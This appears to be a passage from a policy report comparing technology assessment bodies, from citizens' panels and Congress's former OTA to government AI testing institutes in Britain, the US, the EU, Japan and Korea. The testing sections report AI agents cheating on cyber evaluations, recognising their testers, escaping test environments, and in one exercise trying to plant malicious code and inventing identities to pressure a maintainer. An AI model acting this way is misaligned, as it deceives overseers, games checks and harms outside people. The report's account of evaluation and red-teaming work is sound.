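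Elsewhere, politicians and researchers are still asking for a citizens' assembly on AI. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI made this one of the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its vice chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to act. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar call for a permanent British assembly of randomly selected members of the public. The organizers reached that recommendation through a stakeholder event, the kind of participation that Sclove found insufficient at OTA.

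The most ambitious proposal, made by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, is for an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity, independent of national governments and the leading AI companies, to decide how fast the technology advances. More modestly, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into international talks on governing AI.

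### Objections over size, cost and effect

Sclove accepts that fifteen people are too few to represent a country statistically, and treats their judgment as an inexact guide to what the public would think if it had time to study the question. Self-selection is a harder problem. He writes that panelists "do not self-select" because organizers choose them at random to match the population. But under the Danish procedure he describes, at least nine in ten people who received a letter did not reply, and the Board chose from those willing to write a page about themselves. Matching the panel to the population by age and occupation does not correct for other differences between people who volunteer and people who don't.

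Larger exercises reduce the problem of small panels but give participants less time to learn. In 2009 the Danish Board coordinated a one-day deliberation on climate change by about 4,000 people in 38 countries, at roughly $900 per participant. A typical European consensus conference cost about $18,000 per participant, but its 16 members met for seven or eight days.

The people who choose a panel's witnesses can also steer the panel. Sclove acknowledges that lay panels often reach conclusions within the range of views they have heard. He cites the researcher Joanna Goven, who argues that organizers must stop powerful institutions from defining the question and present the full range of expert opinion. This matters especially for AI, because many of the best-informed witnesses work for the companies under discussion. A steering committee with members from opposing sides, as in Denmark, offers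 some protection.

Supporters have a reasonable answer to objections about cost. A European conference with about 15 lay members cost between $150,000 and $300,000, and Sclove estimated $400,000 to $800,000 for an American one with 24 members. An OTA study cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. Organizers needed 2 to 12 months, much less than OTA usually took. But a panel is quick and cheap partly because it relies on research that others have already paid for. If nobody has tested what an AI model can do, a lay panel cannot find out by asking good questions. A government that wants citizen panels on AI will therefore also have to fund expert work.

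The remaining objection is that nobody has to respond to a panel's conclusions. Most of the 16 American exercises that Sclove counted by 2010 were university research projects with no tie to a government decision. That year he and others set up ECAST, a network of universities, museums and policy institutes, to run more of them. *Technology Assessment and Public Participation* explains that the founders chose this route because they saw little prospect of a major official initiative. Independence let them start without Congress, but Sclove expected that such a network would have to work harder than a congressional agency to get policymakers' attention.

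Supporters reply that panels should only advise. Some members of Congress feared that citizen panels would usurp their authority, and Sclove answered that elected representatives who listen to lobbyists every day lose nothing by also hearing from informed citizens. He has a point, and a panel of 15 volunteers with binding power would be answerable to no one. But if sponsors don't have to respond to a panel's advice, they can take only what suits them. Sclove warned in Issues in Science and Technology against using citizens to give a "veneer of legitimacy" to decisions already made. Landemore's assembly would be independent of every government, but it would still need some government to enforce its decisions.

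A sponsor could meet much of this objection by promising, before the panel meets, to answer each recommendation in writing and give reasons for any it rejects. Elected officials would still make the decision, but they would find it awkward to ignore the panel. It is much easier for a sponsor to welcome the advice politely. In the headline of a November 2026 announcement about a panel on a different subject, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, the European Commission commits only to welcoming the advice.

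## The case for government laboratories that test AI models

Citizens can judge whether a risk is worth taking, and an expert office can summarize what researchers know about it, but neither can find out whether a new AI model would help an amateur break into a power company's network. Supporters of AI institutes argue that reading and interviewing cannot answer such questions, so the state needs its own testers with access to the model.

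### Why reading is not enough

The developers of a large language model choose its training data and computing power, but they have to test it to find out what it can do, whereas a bridge engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before it is built. An analyst who interviewed every engineer at the AI company would so learn only what the company had already tested. Test results also depend on effort, because a model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions, software tools or some extra training. When a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task, the model may therefore still be capable of it.

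Developers also benefit when tests find their models safe. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister in 2023, as saying, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Academics could check the companies, but they usually get a model only after its release, with filters that refuse the most dangerous requests. State testers can get it earlier and without the filters, and can draw on what security agencies know about attackers.

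OTA was not allowed to run its own laboratories, but this probably did little to limit its work on most subjects, because other organizations ran experiments and OTA could compare their results. There may be no independent results to compare for an unreleased AI model. OTA's board could subpoena documents, but a company's documents cover only the tests it chose to run.

Laboratory work can also be fast. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. OTA's full studies took far longer, though they covered much more than one model's hacking ability.

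### How an institute tests a model

The fullest public account of the procedure is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in October 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Some parts of the procedure described below were pilots or goals at the time.

Testing an unreleased model starts with a voluntary agreement. American officials signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the agency that houses the American center. The terms cover tests before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation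 signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none.

Testers at the British institute ask for the model that the public will use and for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also want to switch the filters on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and discuss their findings with the company's own testers. Companies expect secrecy in return for this access. The institute gives each company and each test a code name, and only staff on a named list see the material.

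An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download the model's files. In July 2026 British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

Companies often grant access to a model shortly before release, so the institute's staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and the format of the final report in advance, and reviewers approve them before access begins. Staff also give the same tasks to people or existing models, because a score of 60 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how a novice or an expert would score.

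Testing for dangerous capabilities then moves from cheap methods to expensive ones:

- Automated tests put many questions to the model, for example on troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Another model grades the answers against a checklist that experts wrote, and human graders check the grader.
- In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a multi-step job. Many of these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text, so scoring is simple.
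- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get help with a specific crime or an open-ended goal. This gives more insight, but the specialists usually try each scenario only once.
- In human uplift studies, people attempt a task with the model's help, and the testers compare them with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring what a malicious novice would gain, but they take too long to run for every danger.

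The institute runs the automated tests on everything, which takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting. After a worrying result, it spends another one to two weeks on closer work by hand. After a large jump in ability, it does full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

Testers of safeguards check whether the protections in a model's public version would stop a determined attacker. They try to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse, then tell the developer which attacks worked so that it can fix the weakness. The AI Security Institute's index of its publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes an automated attack from February 2026 that could defeat the best-defended systems.

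The findings then go to the developer, ideally before release, and to the government. The institute also briefs ministers on the wider trend. In a letter dated November 29, 2026, it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day and, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), asked the institute to publish it.

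The AI Security Institute publishes results for named models, mainly on hacking. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free. It keeps the details of its methods secret, even from the companies, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. This makes its results harder for outsiders to check than an OTA report, whose readers could look up the sources.

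### Limits and dangers of testing

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. In 2024 the British institute said the science was too new for testers to certify any system as safe, and admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to have found everything a model could do. It often cannot test the real danger directly, since nobody should try to make a pathogen to see whether a model helps. Instead, it uses harmless tasks and has to argue that they resemble the dangerous ones.

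Later work has added to these doubts. Tests that use more computing power can reveal abilities that smaller tests miss, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In an earlier experiment, an agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. A model that can recognize its testers might behave better for them than for anyone else.

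Testing also carries a risk of harm. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in July in which agents acted against real people and organizations. Staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do at full strength. In 10 of 122 runs, agents left the exercise and took 19 such actions in all, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

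The activity began on July 25, but the institute didn't notice it until July 28, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. They stopped the tests within an hour of noticing the activity, and the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. After restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, it was ready to resume most of its testing by October 1, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

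Supporters can fairly reply that the episode revealed deceptive behavior no interview would have uncovered, and that the institute published its own mistakes. But the agents behaved this way on the open internet, where an alert volunteer was the only safeguard. An office that only reads reports cannot have this kind of accident, so a government that builds a laboratory has to pay for containment as well as testers.

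Laboratories also have a narrower scope than OTA did. The institute chose misuse, loss of human control, effects on society and safeguards as its main subjects, and it gives priority to risks that could be severe and that government is well placed to study. It has studied persuasion and workplace productivity, but nobody there is responsible for laying out policy options for legislators. No lay panel helps choose the risks it studies, so Sclove's complaint about hidden values applies to the institute too.

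The institute does not work for Parliament either. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. An expert office in the legislature would have found it hard to keep its own members waiting that long.

The testers may not all have to work for the state. Nonprofits such as METR also test models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the institute could help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service would then certify. That would spread the work, though a firm that depends on developers for its fees has a reason to please them. Some tests would also need secret information that a government would not give to a private company.

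### Five bodies compared

Governments set up the five bodies below in 2023 and 2024. The European Commission's AI Office enforces a law, while the other four advise.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Access to models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | Science ministry | Government decision | Voluntary | None |
| CAISSI, United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Government decision | Voluntary | None |
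| AI Office, European Union | European Commission | AI Act | Commission can demand it | Commission can fine companies and restrict models |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | A public agency under the economy ministry | Government decision | Voluntary | None |
| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | A public research institute under the science ministry | AI Basic Act | Voluntary | None |

Britain's AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly owned supercomputers. The government promised it another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its annual budget is more than ten times what Takano and his colleagues sought to restart a technology office for Congress. Testing models costs more than reading research, and the institute also has to compete with AI companies for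 staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technical experts.

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration changed its name and mission in 2025, and it has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. A company may share more with a contact point than with an inspector, but critics of the design would object that the company decides what to share.

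Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency and has concentrated on guidance for testers. South Korea's belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute and has a firmer legal basis than Britain's, because the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. The Act does not make the Korean institute a regulator.

Small institutes can still contribute through the network described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its ten members, which include all five bodies in the table, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on testing. An earlier joint exercise tested in nine languages whether AI agents would assist with fraud or leak sensitive information. A model's safeguards may be weaker in Korean than in English, which an institute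 in London or Washington could easily miss.

A serious weakness of voluntary access is that it can stop. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from the British until US agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days. Even when access is secure, the British institute can't delay a release that worries it.

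A cross-party committee of MPs wants to change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory right to examine models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a model's deployment. The committee praises the institute's work but points out that a company that cooperates is not obliged to act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

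New powers would also have drawbacks. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, as the committee acknowledges, so a British order might only keep a model out of Britain. The AI Security Institute's relationship with companies might also change, since engineers will talk less freely to someone who can use their answers against them. The institute has so far avoided that role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers and offers its expertise to help the industry write standards.

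### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission does not depend on a company's consent, because the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers. Since August 2025, these have applied to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

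Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can begin by demanding documents. If these don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the law's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It can require access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk, or it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or require its withdrawal.

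Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The fines also apply to a company that refuses access, whereas a company that declines a British request is not fined.

The law still leaves a gap before release, because developers don't need the Commission's approval to put a model on the market and the Act exempts research and testing done beforehand. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported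 on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The investigations could show how far its powers extend.

A developer could also avoid European testers by not selling its model in Europe. It would give up a large market, but people elsewhere could still use the model for cyberattacks on Europeans. A right to inspect source code helps only an agency whose staff can understand what they find, so the Commission needs the same scarce experts as the British, in addition to its lawyers.

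### Three American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that members of the US Congress put forward in 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. This would combine assessment with regulation, which Congress avoided with both OTA and GAO. None of the bills would override stricter state laws, so developers would still face several sets of rules.

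Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could adapt as tests improve, which helps while testers still disagree about how to measure danger. But developers would have little warning of what might get a model blocked, and the regulator would find its decisions harder to defend in court without a written standard.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, so testers would no longer have to hurry to meet the company's launch date. It is the strictest of the three on release and the most affected by the weaknesses of testing. If testers can't certify that a model is safe, officials will have to approve models on incomplete evidence or hold back useful ones for lack of proof. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the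 company during development, which the British institute now regards as a growing danger.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would address that problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could watch models that the public never sees, and would not need a new agreement for each test. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

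Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to see problems as the engineers do, and the company might later offer them jobs. A more immediate difficulty is that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In 2026 the British institute found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, so that length could double several times before the first evaluator arrived.

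## The case that institutions do not travel between political cultures

Skeptics argue that a parliament can copy the law that created an assessment body abroad but not the habits that made people listen to it. Congress could order OTA to report to its committees, but no law could have made rival lobbyists willing to sit on the same panel, or made both parties accept a neutral list of options as a fair account of a dispute. Skeptics expect the same law to produce an office that nobody uses in a country without those habits. Their objection applies to expert offices, citizen panels and testing laboratories, because supporters of all three cite foreign examples and assume that other countries could build their own.

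### How a public tests what experts say

Much of the theory behind this view comes from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard. Her *Civic Epistemologies* uses that phrase for how a country's people expect the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. People in one country may trust a finding because it survived a hostile lawyer's questions, while people in another may trust it because it comes from a scientist with a long record of public service. People rarely write these expectations down, so someone from another country who copies an institution's organization chart will miss them.

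Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares how three countries governed biotechnology, including genetically modified crops. American officials decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough, because they saw genetic engineering as an extension of older breeding methods. By 2000 the United States grew about two-thirds of the world's modified crops. British policy was also fairly permissive until 1996, when the public learned that government advisers had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not spread to people and had concealed their doubts. Ministers then set up a broader advisory commission, held a national debate, and approved one modified maize while refusing two other crops. Germany's Bundestag passed a strict law in 2004 that restricted the land available for modified crops, set up a national register, and made growers pay neighbors whose fields they contaminated.

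Jasanoff found related differences over abortion, fertility treatment and stem cells, and concluded that each country had a settled way of handling uncertainty about new technology.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly governs innovation | The market | Expert bodies | Legislation |
| How controversies end | One side wins | Consensus | Reasoning from principle |
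| Who holds decision-makers to account | Courts | Parliament and administrators | The legislature |

These habits affect the kind of advice people will accept. In *Restoring reason* (2005), Jasanoff links American officials' preference for numerical risk estimates to their exposure to lawsuits, because a calculation looks objective. In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), she argues that Americans defend expert advice mainly by appealing to good science and neglect the committees that turn science into judgments. The British have tended to rely on the standing of individual experts, and the Germans on committees that include every relevant point of view.

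The three countries' assessment bodies fit this pattern reasonably well. In Germany, TAB takes its drafts to representatives of every party. A four-page briefing from POST's small, trusted staff suits the British Parliament, but an opponent in the US Congress would probably attack one like it for showing so little of its evidence.

Jasanoff's comparison explains the design of these bodies better than their existence. All three countries founded one, and OTA, the most admired, closed in the culture that produced it. A country's habits can also change, as Britain's did after 1996. In a talk described in the STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, Jasanoff herself asked whether the state is the right unit to study and how to treat differences within it.

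Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, asks why anyone should compare cultures if approaches can't move between them, and complains that scholars in this field don't test their positions against real-world evidence. Jasanoff agrees that nobody can "graft another nation's political forms onto one's own", but thinks comparison shows people that other arrangements are possible. The evidence Sudall wants would have to come from countries that tried to import an assessment body.

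### Seven latecomers in Europe

Some of that evidence comes from an EU-funded project called PACITA. Between February 2012 and March 2013, its researchers studied Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal and the Belgian region of Wallonia, none of which had a parliamentary assessment body. In each place, a local team worked with one from an experienced institute to read policy documents, interview people involved in science policy and hold discussions. The researchers wanted technology assessment to spread, so their mostly discouraging findings are more convincing than a critic's would be.

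Hennen, Nierling and Mosoni-Fried (2016), in *Expanding the TA Landscape*, compare seven European countries and regions with Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, when parliaments there founded technology assessment offices. Western European governments already had strong research systems by then, and citizens' groups were fighting for a say in planning and science policy. In most of the seven, the public took little interest in science policy, and governments cared more about getting new technology than controlling it. Bulgaria spent 0.6 percent of its national income on research and development in 2010, against 2.0 percent across the EU. Government agencies often used foresight, which helps them choose fields to invest in, but many officials had never heard of technology assessment.

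Creating new agencies had not helped much. Each Hungarian government reorganized its science advice at least once in a four-year term, and people in several countries doubted that the new bodies worked. Many interviewees said that administrations held consultations and then ignored the arguments. Ireland's system of advisory bodies was well developed but remained closed to everyone except officials and experts. Hennen and colleagues warn that none of the models tried in Europe might suit these countries. For Bulgaria and Lithuania, the researchers recommended a network of existing institutions that would share the work under one coordinator.

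Boavida and Moniz (2015) give another reason in *Technology Assessment in Non-PTA Countries*. Under Soviet rule, scientists in Eastern Europe had to produce evidence that supported the regime, and the public there still tends to be suspicious of science-based policy advice.

Other failures they describe have less to do with culture. Two Walloon ministers announced a technology assessment institute in May 2011, but politicians then disagreed over whether it should also serve French speakers in Brussels. The decree meant to settle the matter was still stalled in 2015. Flanders, also in Belgium, had run an institute for years. In Portugal, a 2013 proposal for a parliamentary unit failed for reasons that are unclear but may include money.

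Boavida and Moniz conclude that the energy of local supporters seems to matter more than the cultural setting. That energy was not enough in Portugal, though, where parliament still had no technology assessment unit even after a doctoral program had started 20 research projects on the subject.

### Japan's repeated attempts

Japan had plenty of science, a functioning democracy and an early start. A mission from the Japan Techno-Economics Society, founded by company executives, brought the idea of technology assessment home from the United States in November 1969, before OTA existed. *Activities without Institutionalization*, by Shiroyama, Yoshizawa and colleagues, describes the case studies that the government's Science and Technology Agency began in 1971. One, on pesticides, was as broad as anything Sclove later asked of OTA. The analysts worried that saving labor on farms would drive young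 workers away, break up families and weaken village arts. The study had no visible effect on agricultural policy.

In 1973 the agency tried out assessment on its own programs. Its planning staff feared resistance from the bureaus in charge of nuclear power and space, so five bureaus each assessed their own projects. The trade ministry commissioned a study of solar energy, and the researchers pointed out that the program ignored insulation and other ways of using less energy. The ministry had no procedure for acting on the advice and made little use of it.

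An official then lobbied members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, in 1977 and 1978 for an office like OTA, but they weren't interested. By 1994 interest had grown enough for about 150 members from different parties to form an association on science policy. *Limits of Past Practices and Possible Future Institutionalization of TA in Japan* (Shiroyama, 2010) reports that the association tried to submit bills for a parliamentary office in 1995 and 1997 and dissolved in 2002 without success. The same group had played a large part in passing a basic law on science and technology in 1995, so its members could work across party lines when they cared enough about a bill.

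The Danish consensus conference also reached Japan. In 2000 a society under the agriculture ministry held one on genetically modified crops. The ministry was wary of letting the lay panel restrict its policy, so it funded the conference as a research project. The panel's report covered issues from health to the economic gap between rich and poor countries, but the main result was a program to monitor the crops. Hokkaido's regional government later tied a conference more closely to a decision by holding one while it reviewed its own rules on growing such crops.

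Shiroyama blames Japan's failure to found a lasting technology assessment body on the Diet's weak interest, on early methods that tried to fit everyone's values into one quantified system, and on the lack of a route from a report to a decision. Political culture may explain some of this, but ordinary incentives explain much of it. Ministries had little reason to pay for criticism of their own programs, and Diet members saw little to gain from a new office. In 2010 Shiroyama thought a recent change of government had created an opening. But Shiroyama and Matsuo (2024) report in *Technology assessment and TA-like activities in Japan* that the country still has no established system, although universities and a public research funder do similar work, some of it on AI.

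### Twelve countries compared

A 2023 comparison by researchers in globalTA, a worldwide network of people who do technology assessment, covered a much wider range of political systems. They interviewed members in Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Czechia, India, Poland, Russia, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. Each member then wrote a short report to a common outline, and the researchers sorted the technology assessment activities by how close they were to politics, science or the public.

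They also looked up each country's score on the liberal democracy index of the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group. India, China and Russia had low scores, and all three had few stable, formal organizations for technology assessment. High-scoring countries varied. The United States, South Korea, Chile and Poland had specialized offices or services, while in others, such as Australia and Czechia, the work was largely informal and confined to academia. On this evidence, democracy may help an assessment body become established, but it is not enough to create one.

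The researchers also considered whether presidential systems are more likely to set up such offices, since a legislature separate from the executive has a greater need for its own advisers. The United States fits this pattern, but South Korea put its main body under the executive, and Germany and Austria have parliamentary offices even though their systems are not presidential. The researchers called the system of government a rather weak predictor. They thought it more promising to study how each society argues over technology, what role science plays in its politics, and how developed its economy and research are.

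The study urges caution about the correlation with democracy because it covers few countries and has only brief reports on each. Its sample is another reason for caution, since the countries came from a network's members and places where nobody does this work are missing. The V-Dem index also counts a legislature's ability to check the executive as part of liberal democracy, so a country with a weak parliament gets a lower score. Such a country is also less likely to have a parliamentary office, so part of the correlation may come from how the index is built.

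### Copying the form without the function

Policy transfer is political scientists' term for using one country's institutions or policies in another. In an influential 2000 account, David Dolowitz and David Marsh distinguish several degrees of borrowing. A government can copy a foreign program outright, adopt only the ideas behind it, combine parts of several programs, or take inspiration from one. They also identify three causes of failure. The borrowers may not understand how the original works, may leave out the parts that made it succeed, or may ignore differences between the two countries.

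Japan's agriculture ministry adopted the lay panel, expert witnesses and final report of the Danish conferences, but left out their essential link to parliament. The Danes had held their conferences in parliament, on subjects that legislators would soon debate, whereas the Japanese panel reported to a research program.

A government that copies the name and structure of a familiar agency may win approval from donors or allies even if the copy does nothing useful, and so feel little pressure to improve it. The development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that survive because they look like dangerous ones. The reorganized advisory bodies in PACITA's countries may be examples, although PACITA's researchers more often blamed changes of government.

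Mimicry is hard to identify from outside. Catalonia's parliamentary body consists of ten legislators and ten representatives of scientific institutions, and in 2015 it had no staff and no budget. It still produced reports and advice, so it may be a cheap design that suits a regional parliament rather than mimicry. To tell which, a researcher would have to find out whether legislators used the reports.

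### How the idea spread anyway

Many countries have nonetheless borrowed OTA's idea successfully. EPTA's membership covers more than twenty legislatures, including some in countries that changed their whole political system after 1972, though it also counts associates without a dedicated office, such as Japan. The offices in France, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have all lasted more than thirty years, which is hard to explain if such institutions cannot move between political cultures.

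The founders of these bodies changed what they borrowed. Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich (2014), in *Embracing Variety*, found that no two of the bodies they studied were very similar, and that OTA had been ten to fifteen times the size of the average European one. In France, OPECST's planners considered having scientists do the analysis and legislators draw the conclusions. The legislators soon decided that turning scientific results into policy conclusions was political work, so they took on the whole assessment with help from their staff. Germany kept the analysis with scientists and the conclusions with legislators.

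Legislators in these countries, like members of Congress in the 1960s, had reasons to want advisers of their own. An institution is more likely to survive in a new country if the people it serves there already have the problem it was meant to solve. This also helps explain what happened in Japan, where the officials who wanted an office had to persuade legislators that they needed one.

Countries can therefore borrow institutions from one another, but there is good evidence that they cannot borrow them unchanged. This claim is harder to disprove than the claim that they cannot borrow them at all, because a supporter can attribute any success to adaptation and any failure to culture. It is useful only if people can use it to make predictions.

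### What to expect of AI institutes

AI institutes could test such predictions. The OTA model took eleven years to reach France and eighteen to reach Germany. Governments in London, Washington, Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul set up bodies to test or oversee advanced AI within about two years, so each had little time to learn what made the others work.

If Jasanoff is right, institutes with similar names will come to do different jobs, and they have already begun to. The British institute relies on expert testers with no formal powers. The American center has become a contact point for companies, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces a detailed law. These roles resemble the British, American and German columns of Jasanoff's table, although the EU is not Germany and such patterns are easy to see in hindsight.

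Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would be a better test of Jasanoff's account, because it would require approval before release, and she does not expect Americans to treat innovation that way. Her account would look weaker if Congress passed the act and the public accepted it. Drug regulation is already an exception, since the United States has long required approval before companies sell new drugs.

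The institutes' technical methods should travel much more easily than their roles. A test of a model's hacking ability gives roughly the same score in Seoul as in London if testers set it up the same way, and the institutes have already run joint exercises. But governments with access to the same research on genetically modified crops made different rules about growing them. Governments may likewise agree on what an AI model can do and disagree on whether anyone should release it. A shared test would still help by narrowing the argument to what risks each country will accept.

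Some institutes may also turn out to have little influence on decisions. One warning sign would be that no minister, regulator or legislator asks for an institute's findings, even though it publishes guidance and attends international meetings. Japan's institute is worth watching for this because it sits under the economy ministry, the successor to the trade ministry that made so little use of its solar study in the 1970s.

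## Why some bodies were closed or remade and others survived

Other countries copied OTA, but the US Congress closed it in 1995. The Flemish parliament and the Danish state gave up their own assessment bodies in 2012. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission before it was two years old. People have offered five explanations for such changes: perceived bias, cost, duplication of other agencies' work, too few users, and a new party in power. All five fit OTA to some degree, so we cannot tell from its history alone which ones mattered. The other three cases help, as do two bodies that survived similar pressure. GAO kept going after the Congress that closed OTA cut its budget, and Britain's AI Security Institute outlasted the government that founded it.

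### How Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had campaigned on the Contract with America, which proposed large cuts in federal spending. *Closing OTA* (Blair, 2013) reports that the Contract singled out OTA, by far the smallest agency of its kind. In March 1995, Senator Connie Mack said he intended to end the office's funding, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Mack, a Florida Republican, chaired the Senate subcommittee on Congress's own budget.

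Representative Ron Packard, Mack's counterpart in the House, wrote a bill with no money for OTA. He argued that other agencies could do the same work, that some reports had come too late, and that the office had spread into subjects beyond science (Congressional Record, June 21, 1995). Mack made a similar complaint in the Senate, saying that an OTA report on estimates of national health spending had little to do with technology.

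*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces the charge that OTA duplicated other work to the first proposals for the office, and the Congressional Research Service quotes Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, raising it in 1979. By 1995, however, the people making the charge controlled the budget and needed something to cut.

Packard and Mack also blamed OTA for never studying the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that was the largest science project of the period. Congress had canceled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Packard said OTA had refused to study it. In the Senate debate in the Congressional Record (1995), Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, replied that OTA had to wait for a committee to ask, and that the committee chairmen already favored the project and did not want a study. He overstated the rule, since OTA's board and director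 could also start studies. But a director who started a study of a project that powerful chairmen supported would have taken a considerable risk.

### The vote on moving OTA

There are conflicting accounts of the attempt to rescue OTA. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes that an amendment to transfer OTA's money and staff to CRS "was not passed," but the Congressional Record shows that the House passed it.

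Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, first proposed $18.6 million to keep OTA as it was. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, offered a cheaper substitute that would have moved the office into CRS with $15 million and about 50 fewer jobs. On June 21 the House accepted Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201. That vote only replaced the text of Fazio's amendment, so members still had to vote on the amendment itself.

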